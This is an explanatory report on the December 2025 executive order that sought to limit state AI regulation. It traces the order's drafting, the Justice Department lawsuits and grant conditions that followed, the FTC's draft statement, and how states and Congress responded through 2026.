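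Republicans objected for different reasons. DeSantis worried that states would lose the power to protect their residents and free speech. Others feared that a future Democratic administration would use a single federal rulebook against conservatives. Bannon objected to the technology itself, or at least to how fast companies were building it, and wanted to pause the pursuit of superintelligence until people better understood the risks. He told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest bothered him less than "his judgment", and that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times more regulation than AI did.

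On Monday 8 December Trump announced that he would sign "a ONE RULE Executive Order this week". StateScoop quoted his warning that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" if companies needed 50 approvals every time they wanted to do something.

Sacks published a long post on X the same day, titled "One Rulebook for AI" and aimed mainly at worried Republicans. He opened by denying that the plan was an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium". He argued that a model might be developed in one state, trained in a second, run in a third and delivered over national networks, which made it "clearly interstate commerce" and so a matter for the federal government. This is a strong argument that Congress may regulate AI, but it does not show that states may not, because they regulate many products that cross their borders, from cars to insurance.

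He then answered what he called "the 4 C's":

- **Child safety:** preemption would not apply to state child-safety laws.
- **Communities:** no town would have to accept a data centre that it did not want.
- **Creators:** copyright was already a matter of federal law and would stay one.
- **Censorship:** the federal government could prevent political bias in AI better than the states could. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), he told Republican states that their own laws against bias would have "limited effectiveness" while California had the most market power.

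He added a fifth C, competitiveness, and warned that 50 sets of rules would be "worse than Europe", as Webull quoted him.

Davis, who had been negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team, gave almost the same list in South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*: children, conservatives, communities and creators. He presented it as a concession that he and Bannon's allies had forced from the technology companies, which had first wanted "total amnesty". Davis had reason to exaggerate his success, but Sacks was clearly responding to pressure from that side. Sacks also spoke by phone with governors and their staff that week to explain what the order did and did not contain. Populist Republicans sent the White House two rival drafts, without success.

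### The signing

Trump signed the order in the Oval Office on the evening of Thursday 11 December. Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended. Sacks spoke at Trump's side, and FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* quotes him as saying that the order gave the administration "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations". He said the administration would not push back on all state regulations, and would leave those on children's safety alone, for example.

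Trump said that companies needed "a central source of approval" and that this source could also disapprove. The order creates no such body, and Sacks had spent months arguing against government approval of AI.

Bannon texted a reporter that Sacks, "having face-planted twice" in Congress, "now completely misleads the President on preemption", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Alexandra Givens, who leads the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said in Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) that the order was "designed to chill state-level action" and did nothing about AI's harms. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". The technology trade association NetChoice welcomed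 the order and repeated the patchwork argument.

### What changed between the draft and the order

| Subject | Draft, 19 November | Order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "complex and burdensome" law based on speculation | No mention |
| Colorado's law | May force models to "embed DEI" and produce false results | May force models to produce false results |
| Motive for state laws | A "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | No mention |
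| Targets of the task force | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| States that lose leftover broadband money | Those with AI laws on the Commerce Department's list | Those with "onerous" AI laws on the list |
| Role of Congress | A bill for Trump to review | The administration "must act with the Congress" |
| Carve-outs from the proposed bill | None | Child safety, AI infrastructure, states' own use of AI, "other topics" |
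| Sacks's role in reviewing other grants | None | Agencies must consult him |

The law firm Mintz's *Federal Takeover of AI Governance?* (2025) concluded that the changes to the draft seemed designed to head off some of the opposition. Most of the changes are in the introduction and the section on legislation. The provisions on lawsuits, funding conditions and instructions to the FCC and the FTC kept most of their wording. The title also became friendlier, although the web address of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page still contains the old title.

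Sacks kept all the powers the draft had given his office and gained a new one over grants. Kratsios replaced the director of legislative affairs as Sacks's partner in writing the bill, which partly addressed the complaint about the science office.

### Sacks's assurances and the text

Sacks explained the order in two interviews over the following days. On 12 December he told Bloomberg that the Justice Department would target the most burdensome laws. He was unsure whether it would sue California or New York, but called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive", as Insurance Journal reported. On 16 December he spoke to Hugh Hewitt, a conservative radio host who was delighted with the order. In the transcript, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025), Sacks said the order was "not the preemption itself" but "more of a roadmap". He said the administration would need a law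 from Congress and would choose its lawsuits carefully to win them.

The order supports him on both points. It calls for legislation and repeatedly uses the word "onerous" without defining it. Sacks still opposed SB 53, even though the text doesn't mention California. He told Hewitt that California was "absolutely screwing this up" and repeated his October claim that the law would trap start-ups. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, and the administration could try to apply that description to SB 53.

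The order only partly includes Sacks's assurance on child safety. He told Hewitt that it listed areas in which the administration would not challenge the states. That list, in section 8(b) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), limits only what Sacks and Kratsios could propose to Congress. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such list, so the Justice Department could sue over a state's child-safety law without breaking the order. Sacks may well have meant what he said, but a spoken promise depends on who is in office, and he left his post three months later.

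The promise to communities is also incomplete, because the carve-out for data centres does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms". The proposed bill could still weaken local control over construction if it changed the rules for all large building projects.

The order gave less to creators and opponents of censorship. According to its introduction, the national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected" and "censorship is prevented", but the carve-outs cover neither subject. Sacks's answer on copyright was correct but incomplete, because some of the protections that artists care about come from state laws. The order does not expressly protect one such law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Some Republicans also wanted to keep state laws meant to stop AI companies from suppressing conservative opinions, but the order does not protect those either.

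Sacks was right that the order is not itself a moratorium, since it suspends no state law. But it tells federal agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless they sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while the grant lasts. A state that signed would be placing its own moratorium on those laws.

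## What did the order tell the government to do, and what came of it?

The order gave the administration seven tasks. It completed the two simplest, setting up a group of lawyers and sending Congress a legislative proposal. It missed all three deadlines that fell on 11 March 2026. One of the missing documents was the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws, which other tasks depended on.

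| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| List of onerous state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March | Still unpublished on 24 April |
| Notice on leftover BEAD money | Commerce Department | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April, then promised for the summer |
| Conditions on other grants | All agencies | None | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
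| Disclosure standard for AI models | FCC | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in April |
| Statement on deceptive AI outputs | FTC | 11 March | Draft published in July |
| Proposal for a federal law | Sacks and Kratsios | None | Four pages, published in March |

### The task force and the dormant Commerce Clause

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force a day early in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which she sent to all her staff. She made herself its chair, according to MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026). She needed no new legal power to create it, because the department already files lawsuits on behalf of the United States. Winning those lawsuits is harder than filing them, because a court cannot strike down a state law merely because it conflicts with a president's policy.

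The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the task force may also use any other legal argument the department can find. There were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with, so the commerce argument mattered more.

Courts have long inferred from the Commerce Clause that states may not obstruct interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farms there would have to make most of the changes.

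The Supreme Court still ruled for California, rejecting the pork producers' main argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The doctrine mainly targets laws that favour local companies over outsiders, and California's rule treated all farmers alike. SB 53 and the Colorado law also treat local and outside companies alike.

The administration has a slightly stronger argument under an older test. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why, and most of them kept the test. Five thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, though one of those five believed that judges could not weigh it against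 the benefits to California.

The administration could argue that AI is a stronger case than pork. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for Californian customers, but a company can hardly train a separate model for every state. This argument has some force against a law that changes how a model behaves, but very little against SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and report incidents without altering its model.

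### The Colorado case

The Justice Department's first court case against a state AI law rested on a different part of the Constitution. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205, which was then due to take effect on 30 June. The department moved to join the lawsuit on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department filed its own complaint asking the court to declare the law invalid and block it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

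The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the department's Civil Rights Division, said the law made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The announcement did not mention the task force.

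The first argument is that a company can even out results only by treating people differently because of their race or sex. But federal law has contained similar rules on unintentional discrimination for decades, and the Supreme Court upheld their use in housing in 2015. The Court has since become more hostile to policies that consider race, most clearly in its 2023 decision on university admissions, so the argument might have succeeded.

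The exemption for diversity was easier to challenge because it treated discrimination differently depending on its purpose. But it had less effect than the department implied, since federal civil rights law would still have applied to an employer that used software to prefer applicants of one race. A court could also have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the Colorado law in place.

On the day the department moved to intervene, it joined xAI and Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, in asking the court to pause the case's deadlines. StateScoop reported that this was meant to give legislators time to reconsider the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ruled on 27 April that Colorado could not enforce the law until the court had decided on xAI's request to block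 it, and could not penalize companies for anything they did up to 14 days after that decision. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, instead reported that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both the pause and the intervention within hours. Cole also stressed that Weiser had agreed to the pause voluntarily.

In May legislators replaced the law. The new version requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about them in areas such as jobs, education, housing and banking. It drops the bias audits and the diversity exemption, which were much of what the department had objected to.

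The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason legislators changed the law. Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, legislators had already postponed it, and his working group delivered a replacement plan in March, before xAI sued. But nobody had introduced a bill based on that plan when the case paused, so the lawsuit may have led legislators to act sooner.

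In August the department backed xAI again, this time in the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point without joining the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and a ban on such tools protects both. Minnesota could not have used the order to hold the administration to that promise, because under section 9 the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

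The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November 2026. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). This work is different from suing states, and it is unclear whether the new task force affects the old one.

### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department had to list at least two kinds of state law: those that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and those that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. It could also praise laws that encourage innovation. The order relies on a statute describing the work of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that handles internet policy and runs the BEAD programme. That statute does not mention judging state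 AI laws, but an agency needs little authority to publish an opinion. The list would not have invalidated any law, but a state whose law was listed could lose money or face a lawsuit.

The second category gives the administration a better argument against SB 53 than the dormant Commerce Clause does. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this part probably violated the First Amendment by forcing the companies to speak on controversial subjects. California could reply that SB 53 mostly requires companies to report facts about safety tests and accidents, which courts more often let governments demand from businesses.

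Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list was more than a month late. A White House official promised more progress in the "weeks and months ahead". It is unclear whether the department finished the list later in the year.

The delay also held up the FCC, which had 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models. The order cites no statute for this task. The FCC regulates communications such as telephone, radio and cable services, and AI models do not obviously belong among them. Supporters could argue that most people reach AI over networks the FCC oversees, though the same argument would apply to online banking. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* pointed out that an appeals court ruled in 2016 against the FCC's attempt to override state limits on city-owned broadband networks.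 The order required the FCC only to decide whether to adopt a standard, so the agency could have complied by considering one and rejecting it.

### Broadband money and other grants

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but the Supreme Court has held that the conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not amount to coercion. A federal agency has no spending power of its own, so it can add a condition only if Congress has authorised it to. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against Trump on this ground when he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities.

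The BEAD statute divides the money among states by a formula and lists what they may spend it on, ending with any other use that the head of NTIA considers necessary for the programme's goals. The administration could argue that this last use gives NTIA discretion over money left after a state has paid for its networks. The order also told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, presumably to show that the condition relates to the purpose of the money.

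That connection is weak, because a rule about reporting AI accidents has almost no effect on the cost of laying fibre to a farm. Opponents could add that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a similar condition in July 2025, although judges are wary of reading much into a proposal that Congress rejected.

Other grants might give the administration more room, because agencies often have discretion over who receives them and on what terms. That discretion depends on the statute behind each grant, and the order told agencies to check whether they could add conditions.

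California shows how much money a state could lose. Congress's formula originally gave it about $1.86 billion in BEAD funds. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, after the administration had pushed states to choose cheaper technology, California's grant for building networks was $1.42 billion. If the Commerce Department listed SB 53, California would keep the $1.42 billion under the order but could lose the remaining $440 million or so. The order doesn't let California get that money by promising not to enforce SB 53, because such agreements apply only to the other grants. California could also lose some of those grants.

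Losing $440 million would hurt broadband projects, but California could afford to keep its law because its annual budget is more than $300 billion. Across all states, about $20 billion, nearly half of the programme, was still on hold in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, told a House subcommittee that guidance on the money would come "this summer".

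The administration attached new conditions to California's network grant, but the reported dispute was about internet providers. Dayen wrote that accepting the money would stop California from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted it anyway, but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on companies that must offer phone service to everyone in an area. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state's objections did not change NTIA's position. A state with a listed AI law might also take the money and dispute the conditions afterwards.

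### The FTC's draft statement

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. In July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to publish a draft statement on how that ban applies to AI. In the draft, the FTC assumes that AI companies lead people to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains its model to serve an ideological aim could be deceiving its customers. The FTC argued that federal law displaces any state law that requires such deception.

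By then Colorado had replaced the law that the order criticised, but the FTC objected to the new one too. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies could still be liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a product, and the commission feared that they would distort their models to avoid liability.

The argument's weakness is that the FTC accepts disclosure as a defence. A company that clearly tells users what its model aims to do is not deceiving them, although a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. A company could therefore usually obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing any changes it had made. Arnold & Porter suggested the possible reply that a state law can also be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. The FTC might say that Colorado's law pushes companies into changes that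 are hard to explain to users.

The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argued that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers were accurate enough, and that the FTC could not displace state laws that Congress had left alone. The FTC would probably answer that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. That is true of false advertisements, but the principle is much harder to apply to a model's answer on a disputed political question.

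Comments on the FTC's draft policy statement closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) still listed the draft as in consultation after that date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

### The White House proposal and Sacks's departure

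The White House published its proposal for a federal law in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Presidents may recommend any legislation, so this task raised no legal difficulty, and Congress was free to ignore the order's carve-outs.

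Sacks stopped being Special Advisor for AI and Crypto the same month and moved to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The order required agencies to consult whoever was Special Advisor, rather than Sacks by name. He left before the Commerce Department, the FCC or the FTC had published anything that required this consultation.

### What the states did

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit. Levy (2026) quoted her in a June Associated Press report, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, but gave no number. Republicans introduced some of these bills. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed laws on chatbots, as did Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon. Levy also found that legislators had moved from broad laws on bias to narrower rules.

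The administration had more success with direct pressure on Republican states. In Utah, a bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Florida's House refused to advance Governor DeSantis's AI bill, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting.

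Democratic states went ahead with laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump signed the order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

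Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. Almost every legislator in both parties voted for it.

Sacks correctly predicted that states would demand similar reports on different deadlines. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York will allow three. But the companies with the heaviest duties under both laws can easily afford to keep track of two deadlines.

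### Congress

Congress did not pass a law overriding state AI rules in the year after the order. In June, senior members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

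Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers in general. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others.

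The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are far from the "minimally burdensome" standard the order called for. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so large developers would still have to pay for Illinois's audits.
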